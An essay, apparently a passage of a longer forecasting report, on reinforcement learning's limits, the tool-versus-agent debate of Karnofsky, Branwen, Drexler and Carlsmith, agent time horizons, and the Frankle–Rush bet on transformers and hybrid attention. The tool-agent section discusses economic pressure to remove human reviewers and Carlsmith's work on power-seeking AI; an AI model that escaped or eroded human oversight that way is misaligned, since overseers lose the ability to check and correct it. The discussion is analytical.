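RL's dependence on checkable answers is better established. Guo and colleagues could not find a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so they used human-annotated examples for those tasks and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. Karpathy wanted objective rewards in 2024, but by 2025 he was pessimistic about RL as the main way to train language models and thought the difficulty was building a large and varied enough set of training environments.

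Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and led the development of o1 and o3. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 calls him a former "RL maximalist" in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). It reports that after GPT-4 he believed large-scale RL was the last missing piece, and that in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. By August 2026, according to the outlet, he had concluded that RL had not led to AGI. Laboratories design the training tasks and the tests around the same abilities, so scores rise reliably, but users bring problems that nobody anticipated. When a model fails on one of them, people have to collect examples and retrain it.

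He had outlined this view in January on the podcast Unsupervised Learning. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* quotes him on what happens when models get stuck: "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly." He added that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after a failure. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of the same conversation, reports that he saw basically no limit to how good a model could become at a skill that developers train directly, but had doubts about everything outside that training. He acknowledged that existing models could solve olympiad problems and prove new theorems.

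The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 because he thought such fundamental research was no longer possible there. His new company is working on learning algorithms beyond pretraining and RL and on architectures meant to scale better than the transformer. According to a securities filing in August, it was seeking up to $500 million (Axios, 2026). He therefore has a financial interest in claiming that current methods fall short, though he was already saying so in January, before the company launched. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes the opposite position in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

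In the January conversation, Tworek also suggested why competitors adopted the same recipe so quickly. He compared AI laboratories to makers of commercial aircraft, whose products look alike because economics leaves little room for other designs. Customers can easily switch to a better or cheaper model, so a company that spends a year on an unusual design risks losing them. If he is right, forecasters can expect leading models to share a training method once one company has shown that it works, but his explanation does not help them predict which method will be next.

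His own record as a forecaster is mixed. He backed RL on language models through years of poor results and was right about the method, but he also thought it might produce AGI in 2025, even though he had better access to the evidence than almost anyone.

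## Tools or agents: a forecast made from commercial incentives

Tworek used the comparison with aircraft makers to explain how competition spreads a design that already works. Between 2012 and 2021, four writers asked what kind of AI people would want to build in the first place. A tool answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do, while an agent pursues a task by taking many actions itself. The writers disagreed about which kind would matter most, and they argued largely from usefulness and competition, with little reference to performance trends.

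### Karnofsky's default

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he was running, did not recommend donations to the institute, which later renamed itself MIRI. He objected that the institute simply assumed AGI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. Such a program calculates which action would do best on some measure, given its data, and displays the result. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, so they could write only the calculation.

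He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". His main evidence was that practically all existing software could work as a tool, including programs that gave better answers than people. He also had a weaker intuition that intelligence always involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them.

Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that they should be stopped with security measures. Even if building agents would be reckless, as this answer suggests, it might still be common. He also expected people to let a tool collect data more freely as particular steps of human review proved safe to skip, and a tool could gradually become an agent this way.

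### Branwen's three premises

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen later revised the essay, which now discusses GPT-3, so not all of it is a forecast from 2016.

Branwen's first premise is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor wants profits more than stock tips. A company that sells the result can therefore charge more than one that sells the advice.

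The second premise is that a person who has to approve each action slows the system down. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If the person takes a share h of the total time and the AI's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If a person takes half the time in a process and an AI takes the other half, making the AI ten times as fast speeds up the process by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8. No improvement in the AI can raise this factor above 2. The incentive to remove the person also grows, because doing so would have doubled the speed before the tenfold improvement but would multiply it by 0.55 / 0.05 = 11 afterward.

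This calculation ignores quality, which the person may improve by catching mistakes. Branwen answers this objection with the example of chess in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' errors, including slips of the mouse.

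The third premise is that acting makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. Branwen offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to tell when acting doesn't help. The practical argument is that a system can learn more efficiently if it chooses which data to study, how long to compute and what to try next.

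A learner that chooses which items to have labeled can need far fewer labels than one that receives them at random. Suppose there are 1,000 items in a row, where every item before some unknown point is safe and every item after it is unsafe. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range finds the boundary in about 10 questions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A learner that receives labels for randomly chosen items needs about 700 for an even chance of locating the boundary exactly, because it needs the labels of both items next to the boundary.

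Branwen conceded that regulation, unusual situations and fear of disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but thought there would always be pressure to adopt them. This forecast is hard to refute because it sets no date by which agents must prevail over tools.

### Services and planners

Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, looked at the same incentives and reached a different conclusion. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he called the practical incentives for building AGI agents "surprisingly weak". By an AGI agent he meant a single opaque system that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Customers want particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no one service needs every ability. He expected developers to keep combining components they could test separately, until the services together covered practically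 everything an AGI could do.

Drexler wrote that people would want AI systems that plan and act, and he treated agents with limited tasks as one kind of service. He thought someone would probably build an AGI agent unless others prevented it, because so many people dreamed of doing so. He and Branwen therefore disagreed mostly about how general and independent agents would be. Drexler thought the need for speed in markets and on battlefields could lead people to give up tactical control, but that they would have little reason to hand over strategic decisions, which allow more time and carry higher stakes.

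The philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighed both sides in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he had written in 2021. He asked whether people would have incentives to build systems that make and carry out plans using a broad and accurate picture of the world, including of what power would let them do. He gave three reasons to expect it:

- Planning and a broad understanding of the world are useful for many of the tasks people want done. Carlsmith gave this the most weight.
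- Training a general planner may be the cheapest way to automate a task, even if the task doesn't require one.
- Planning may develop by itself in a sufficiently sophisticated system, whether or not its designers want it.

Carlsmith counted the second reason as an incentive too. He wrote that if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, people have an incentive to make flammable tables even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones.

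He was more cautious than Branwen, because many tasks, such as translation, did not seem to need planning, and specialised systems might do without it. People had often argued that an AI would need some ability for a task because humans use it, and he thought such claims had a poor record. He also pointed out that a planner can consist of parts that do not plan. One program might propose business plans, another predict their earnings, a third judge whether people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divide the chosen plan into tasks. Together they would do a chief executive's strategic planning, which fits both Drexler's description of specialised components and Branwen's description of a system that plans.

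### What agents could do by late 2026

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became ordinary commercial products in 2025. They read files, change them, run tests and try again. Companies also released computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate the mouse and keyboard.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task such agents can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Its researchers then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve. One way to write such a curve is

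P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the length at which the chance is one half. With H at two hours and b at 1, the agent would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures difficulty and not how long an agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

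In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have reached about five hours by September 2026. But Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

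Statisticians have found problems with the estimates of AI time horizons but not with the upward trend. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

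The agents are weaker on tasks where success cannot be checked automatically. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

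These figures show that by 2026 agents could handle tasks long enough for customers to want to delegate them. They can't confirm anyone's timetable, because none of the four writers predicted a rate of progress.

### Testing Branwen's premises

The first premise, that customers would pay for action, has held up well, though the public accounts don't separate out revenue from agents. Anthropic, which sells both a chatbot and a popular coding agent, had total revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Business users who don't write code brought in less than $75 a month each on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), so agents had not yet become equally valuable in every kind of office work.

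Revenue also shows only that customers pay, not that the business is profitable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, most of it from non-cash accounting charges.

Anthropic's engineers also rely on Claude, which now writes 90 per cent of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Even critics who consider agents dangerous agree that the motive for building them is commercial. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the laboratories' work on agents to business sense and user demand.

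The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Agents work several times faster than people, so a person who checks every step is a bottleneck. But software has not reached the stage chess reached around 2007. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do, so a reviewer who catches such failures still improves the product. This may change as agents get better, and the Amdahl calculation implies that the pressure to drop the reviewer will grow as agents get faster.

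The third premise combines several claims, which have fared differently. Reasoning models write more before answering hard problems, which supports the claim about choosing how long to compute. R1-Zero improved by learning from its own attempts, much as AlphaGo had gone beyond its human examples through self-play. Branwen also argued that a system trained on fixed data could only give its best guess from that data and could not pull itself up "by its bootstraps". GPT-3's range of abilities counts against this, since the model learned them from text collected in advance.

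The premise is also hard to test because Branwen uses "action" broadly, counting attention as an agent-like choice about which parts of the input to use. Transformers depend on attention, but they learn it through ordinary training on text, without acting in the world. By this definition, Google Maps would be an agent if its software used attention.

### What Drexler got right

Drexler would recognise much of the AI industry of 2026. A customer typically gives an agent a limited task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent stops when it finishes. Its learned parameters stay fixed while it works. Developers train new models centrally and release them as upgrades. Drexler expected agents to improve this way, as self-driving cars already did. He also expected AI to speed up AI research by taking over one part of development at a time, without any single system rewriting itself, which is a fair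 description of Claude writing Anthropic's code.

Agents also work in teams. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several other agents that search at the same time. The system did 90 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. By 2026 laboratories were running far larger teams.

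Drexler expected developers to build broad systems from specialized parts, such as separate programs for vision, planning and speech. In Anthropic's system, however, the lead agent and its helpers were all general-purpose language models with different instructions. Drexler argued that packing general abilities into one system would add complexity for little reward, but pretraining on text produced a broad range of abilities in a single model. Once a company had paid for that model, using it for another service often required only new instructions.

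It is still unclear whether people will keep strategic decisions for themselves. In research they mostly do, but METR's results suggest this is because the models aren't yet good enough at such decisions. Drexler's prediction can't be properly tested until they are.

### A loop around a language model

The agents arrived by a different route from the one Branwen's evidence suggested. That evidence came largely from RL research on games, robot arms and systems that design neural networks, and it pointed towards networks that would learn to act by acting. The successful agents began as pretrained language models. Developers then placed each model in a loop, using ordinary software that METR calls a scaffold:

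1. The scaffold gives the model the task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command that runs a program.
2. The model writes a request to use one of them.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model reads the result and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

The model proposes an action, and other software either shows it to a person or executes it, which is the separation Karnofsky described in 2012. He was right that programmers could separate the two steps, but the separation also made it very easy to turn a tool into an agent. Many coding agents, for example, ask the user to approve each command but have a setting that removes this step.

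Putting a model in a loop was not enough to make it a reliable agent. In spring 2023 hobbyists did this to GPT-4 with programs such as AutoGPT, which attracted enormous interest but often repeated themselves or lost track of the task. Later models did better, partly because developers had trained them with RL on tasks with checkable results. This history fits well with a line in the essay's summary, that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. The line would be an impressive forecast if Branwen wrote it in 2016, but it may be a later addition.

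Carlsmith's forecast was more accurate on one point about training. He wrote that training on large amounts of internet text seemed a poor way to limit what a system understands about its strategic situation. Developers did train the models on such text, and the agents built from them started with broad knowledge of companies, computers and people. But his examples of how developers might produce general planners were RL among many agents and something like evolution, followed by further training for specific tasks.

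### How far incentives can take a forecast

Branwen and Drexler both reasoned from incentives, but their forecasts only partly agreed. Both correctly predicted that people would want systems that plan and act. They disagreed about how developers would organise those systems, and each was partly right. Customers care whether an agent fixes their software, but few know or care whether it learned to do so from games or from text. Demand for a result is therefore good evidence that companies will supply it if they can, but little evidence of which design they will use.

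Costs had more influence on the design. By 2023 companies already had language models that could write both plans and computer commands, and adding a loop to one was far cheaper than training an agent from scratch. This fits Carlsmith's point about flammable tables. But to use that point in 2016, a forecaster would have needed to know that a model trained on text would become the cheapest starting point, and they could not have learned this from incentives alone.

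Incentives were just as poor a guide to timing. Companies would have paid for a reliable software agent in 2012 or 2016, but nobody could build one. A safety researcher in 2016 could reasonably have thought it highly likely that future systems would act for long periods with little supervision, and prepared for the risks that follow from that alone. But they would have had much less reason to assume that findings from experiments on game-playing agents would apply to those systems.

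## Will something replace the transformer? The wager that ends on 1 January 2027

Demand for agents gives developers no reason to choose one architecture over another except quality and cost. In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that the transformer would keep winning on those terms. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the result, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on 1 January 2027 "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

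As of early December 2026, the bet ends in less than a month, and Frankle will probably win it. But the terms don't define "Transformer-like", and several of the strongest open models now use the original kind of attention in only about a quarter of their layers.

### Both men expected the transformer to last

Rush explained his side on the CS224U podcast in October 2022 (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He had become interested in S4, a new architecture that was doing well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years and concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important had. The gains had come from data, pretraining and various extensions, and people were still using code close to that of 2017. He took the bet as an optimist about science, hoping that someone like Albert Gu, who had worked on S4 in a lab with a fairly small budget, could invent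 something radically new.

Even so, Rush already thought he would lose. Developers of very large models have to plan years ahead, secure computing power and build the software, so he expected them to avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also expected chipmakers to build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives still harder to try. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

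Frankle gave his reasons in a podcast interview, summarised by TubeGraph, after OpenAI released o1. He said the models in use were still essentially the 2017 transformer with small changes, because its designers had found a good combination of settings early and nobody had a compelling reason to change it. He argued that successful architectures tend to get simpler over time, and gave the example of the transformer replacing the LSTM, a more complex recurrent network. He also thought that science advances in occasional leaps followed by consolidation, which would make a sudden successor unusual. But he left open whether transformers were inherently better than LSTMs or had simply received more of the field's effort.

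Forecasters mostly sided with Frankle, with varying confidence. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a Frankle win traded at 56 per cent in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. One trader had stopped betting against him because they believed researchers would mostly give up searching for architectures and work on reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO.

In May 2024 will_aldred and elifland asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, nearly the same question in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. The combined estimate from 13 forecasters that October was a 72 per cent chance that they would be. By 2025 the estimate, now from 16 forecasters, had risen to 90 per cent. With so few people, a handful of new or revised forecasts could account for the rise.

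Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* set a stricter test of change than the Frankle–Rush wager. It counted any model still recognisable as a modified transformer, and only a design as different from the transformer as the transformer is from recurrent networks would have counted against it. The price rose from 68 per cent in December 2024 to 97 per cent a year later. Much of that rise must reflect the deadline, which was only days away by then, but nobody had announced a leading model without attention either. Traders on the Frankle–Rush market gave Rush a 36 per cent chance of winning with less than nine months to go. Some of them were probably unsure how the two men would classify a hybrid, a model that replaces part of its attention with something that needs less computation.

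### What attention costs

Attention becomes expensive when texts get long. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} w_{t,i} v_i, where w_{t,i} = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_{j≤t} exp(q_t · k_j)

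Here o_t is the layer's output at position t. The product q_t · k_i scores how well the query at t matches the key at i, and the second formula, called softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, and the model must keep every key and value in memory because it may use them for a later token.

Linear attention leaves out the exponential. The model can then add each new token to a running total and discard its key and value:

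S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, o_t = S_t q_t

S_t is a table of fixed size, and v_t k_tᵀ is the table of products of each number in the value with each number in the key. State-space layers, such as those in S4 and its successor Mamba, arrive at something similar from the mathematics of systems that change over time. In the simplest version, they multiply the memory by a matrix A and add the new input x_t, multiplied by another matrix B:

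h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t

Both kinds of layer are recurrent, like the LSTM, since they carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. But an LSTM applies a non-linear function at each step, so it has to finish one step before it starts the next. The new layers use linear steps, which can be combined. After two tokens the memory is A²h₀ + ABx₁ + Bx₂, and a chip can compute these terms in parallel. This makes the new layers practical to train on long texts, unlike the LSTM.

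*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory that one layer of a model with about 7 billion parameters needs for a text of 32,768 tokens. The other figures below follow from the same settings. One MiB is about a million bytes, and a head is one of the units that run in parallel within a layer.

| One layer | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention: comparisons per head | 8.4 million | 537 million | 64 times |
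| Full attention: memory | 64 MiB | 512 MiB | 8 times |
| Linear layer: memory updates per head | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 times |
| Linear layer: memory | 1.05 MiB | 1.05 MiB | none |

Many transformers let several heads share keys and values, which in this example reduces the memory from 512 MiB to 128 MiB, though it still grows with the length of the text. Without this sharing, a group of four layers needs 2,048 MiB. If three of the four are linear, the group needs about 515 MiB, a saving of 75 per cent.

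The whole model's compute rises less steeply than the first row suggests, because each layer also contains a feed-forward network that does the same amount of work for every token. At short lengths, these networks use most of the compute. According to Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, linear attention in theory starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens. That was a long text for a language model in 2020, but a reasoning model or a coding agent can easily produce several times as much in one task, so the case for layers that need less compute has become stronger since Rush and Frankle made their bet.

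Better programming cannot remove the problem entirely. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the time needed to compute attention must grow with the square of the input length, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. A layer whose computing time grows more slowly therefore has to compute something other than attention.

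A small example shows what it may lose. Suppose that a key has two numbers and a value has one, and that the text contains three facts: key (1, 0) with value 5, key (0, 1) with value 2, and key (0.6, 0.8) with value 10. A later token looks up the first fact with the query (1, 0). Linear attention returns

5 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 11

because the third fact partly overlaps with the first in the shared memory. Full attention stores the facts separately. If the model has learned to multiply its scores by 20, the first fact gets 99.97 per cent of the weight, and the answer is almost exactly 5.

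Gated DeltaNet, a linear layer that several recent models use, reduces this interference by letting old contents fade and partly erasing what is stored under a similar key before writing a new value. But a fixed amount of memory can't hold a text of unlimited length exactly, and Merrill and colleagues note that this is why recurrent models struggle with copying and recall.

Recurrent layers have an advantage in state tracking tasks, such as following a ball under three cups while someone shuffles them, where the answer depends on a long series of changes. According to Merrill and colleagues, transformers can't represent such tasks robustly, but some linear recurrent layers can. Combining recurrent layers with attention is therefore an obvious thing to try.

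### Comparisons at equal computing power

Architectures are hard to compare because their ranking can change with size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at several scales and found that the best one at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one. The ordinary transformer improved most reliably with size, though rivals sometimes beat it at a particular amount of compute.

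Two years later, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, by Roger Waleffe and colleagues, compared transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. The pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying from their input and learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers did better than the transformer on average. S4 and Mamba were turning out to be more useful combined with attention than as replacements for it.

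Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much more computing power an LSTM needs than a transformer to reach the same loss. They trained both kinds of model at a range of small sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss, which takes more computing power to reach.

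When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the factor reached 352. They estimated the total gain from all the algorithmic improvements they considered at 3,360. Since such gains multiply, they compared logarithms:

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.72

By this measure, the switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied 72 per cent of the progress. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used a single factor of about 7 for the transformer and a total of about 20,000, which puts the transformer's share at only 20 per cent. It warned that this might understate the gain from the transformer.

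The figure of 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. They concede that better tuning might narrow the gap, because few people have tried to scale LSTMs. It is better established that the advantage grew with size within their experiments. That growth suggests that an inventor with a small budget, the kind Rush was hoping for, could invent the transformer's successor and see only a modest improvement.

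*Olmo Hybrid* is a larger and more recent test. Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size. Three of every four layers in the hybrid used Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. The savings in computing power were about the same as the savings in tokens.

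After pretraining, the hybrid scored 17.1 on programming, against 19.6 for Olmo 3, and it moved slightly ahead only after a further stage of training. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it led by 14.1 points at about 64,000 tokens, but the lead shrank to 6 points when both models used the same method of adapting to long texts. The baseline is also awkward, because three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers and kept the ones with full attention.

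Theory supports both sides. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that when a model has to apply a series of functions one after another, even exponentially more linear layers add only marginally to what a few full-attention layers can do. These results are compatible because they concern different tasks, and neither shows how much full attention a language model needs in practice.

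### What developers shipped

The most widespread change to the transformer, mixture-of-experts, does not change attention, so positions still exchange information in the same way. The developer divides the feed-forward part of a layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore store far more than it uses at any one time. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion for each token, with the router picking 16 of 896 experts, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. A Manifold trader who asked Rush about such models reported that they count as transformers if the experts do.

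Developers disagreed more about replacing attention, and the Chinese company MiniMax changed course twice. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model combined full attention with a linear kind called Lightning Attention. In October 2025 the company released M2, which used full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the decision at the end of that month in a post written on behalf of Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining.

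Sun reports that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests and in the company's own small experiments. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to connect several pieces of information. The team devised a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they did not know whether the measure would still predict performance at a larger scale, or what other weaknesses they had missed. Finding out would have required expensive experiments, even though the technique was meant to save computing power.

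MiniMax also tried switching some layers of a partly trained full-attention model to sliding-window attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the team continued training in many configurations, on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and that every variant got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples. Sun's explanation is that the patterns a model uses to look things up form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. These results are good evidence against converting a model late, but weaker evidence against training a hybrid from the start.

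At about the same time, Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion. *Kimi Linear*, its technical report, says its 48-billion-parameter hybrid is the first of its kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and RL. The model's linear layer, Kimi Delta Attention, is a version of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what it erases from memory. The two companies had tested different linear layers, so both could be right, though each was also explaining a product it had just released.

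Moonshot then built K3 on the same plan. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third among all models on its general index in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. That gain also reflects changes to the experts, the data and the training method, so the figure doesn't show how much the linear layers contributed.

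K3 weakens one of Rush's reasons for expecting to lose. He thought developers of very large models would be too cautious to make major changes, but Moonshot replaced three-quarters of the attention in K3, then the largest open model. It had limited the risk by first trying the design at 48 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also keeps full attention in one layer of four. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) includes a census of designs, in which the most common share of full-attention layers in 2026 was about a quarter.

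Models have since moved further from full attention. In May 2026 VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that MiniMax was moving to sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. Moonshot went further in November with K3.1 Pro. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that it keeps the 69 linear layers and makes the other 24 sparse. In each sparse layer, a learned index picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for the current token to attend to, or about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. The rest stay in memory, and the index may pick them for a later token, but no layer attends to the whole text any more.

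No large model without attention has appeared among the leaders. By September 2026, Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* included 102 designs, among them xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, but that model has only 7 billion parameters.

These models also count against Frankle's argument that architectures get simpler, though he was right that the transformer would survive. Barber (2026) recalls in *LLMs are complicated now* that Meta's Llama models of 2022 and 2023 were a stack of identical transformer blocks. Current models mix compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention, and route tokens through much more than the experts. The systems that recommend posts and products have grown more complex in a similar way, which Barber attributes to the need to make them more capable while keeping running costs low.

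### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The transformer is a good candidate because it consists largely of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform extremely fast. Rush notes that its inventors chose its form of attention partly for efficiency. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on current hardware were also the most intelligent.

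MiniMax's experience shows how the lottery works. Sun found the software for linear attention much less mature than the software for full attention. Many linear layers spend more time moving numbers in and out of memory than calculating, which leaves an expensive processor partly idle. They are also more sensitive to rounding, so it is harder to save space by storing their memory with fewer digits. Companies that serve millions of requests also save money by reusing stored work when conversations begin with the same text, but engineers had developed that technique for transformers and would have to adapt it for linear attention. Sun thought all of these problems were solvable, but a company that chooses a linear design has to pay to solve them.

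The success of an architecture also influences which chips people build. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* introduced a family of transformer-like models for the company's chip, which computes with random fluctuations. Extropic still expects such hardware to lead to new kinds of model eventually, but for now it is adapting its work to transformers because they account for so much of the demand. The makers of Lisp machines faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when mass-market processors overtook theirs.

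Hardware doesn't fully explain the transformer's lead, however. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than processor hours, so a design that merely ran faster on existing chips would show no advantage. The transformer still beat the LSTM by a growing margin. Unequal effort could explain part of the gap, as Frankle suggested, because engineers have spent years learning to tune transformers.

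K3 also shows that a company can overcome the disadvantage if it expects to save enough. Moonshot wrote the missing software for reusing stored work with its linear layers and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The next company to try a similar design will have less to build. Other researchers are trying to make the switch cheaper by converting trained transformers. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this partly as a problem of which layers should keep full attention. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose 8 layers out of 32, so developers need a better method than trying them all.

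### Whether a hybrid counts

Rush and Frankle could easily settle the bet if a pure Mamba model led every benchmark, but a hybrid would be harder to judge. In 2022, Rush was unsure how to count a diffusion model (one that generates its output by gradually removing noise) made mostly of transformer blocks, and said he would have to ask Frankle. When a trader on Manifold asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, the only answer was another trader's opinion.

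Reasonable definitions give different answers for the two Kimi models.

| Test for a transformer | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At least some layers use softmax attention | Yes | Yes |
| Most layers use attention, counting linear attention | Yes | Yes |
| At least one layer attends to the whole text | Yes | No |
| Most layers use softmax attention | No | No |

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* uses the second test and explicitly accepts linear attention. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* instead lists the components a model must have, including multi-head self-attention, and the modifications allowed. In ordinary usage, most people seem to apply a loose test, under which Frankle easily wins the wager. For example, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* calls K3 a mixture-of-experts transformer while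 explaining that three of every four attention layers are linear.

A second difficulty with the bet is that the companies with the highest-ranked models don't publish how their attention layers work. Rush and Frankle may therefore have to classify a model whose structure they can't inspect. Most people would presume it is a transformer of some kind, which also favours Frankle.

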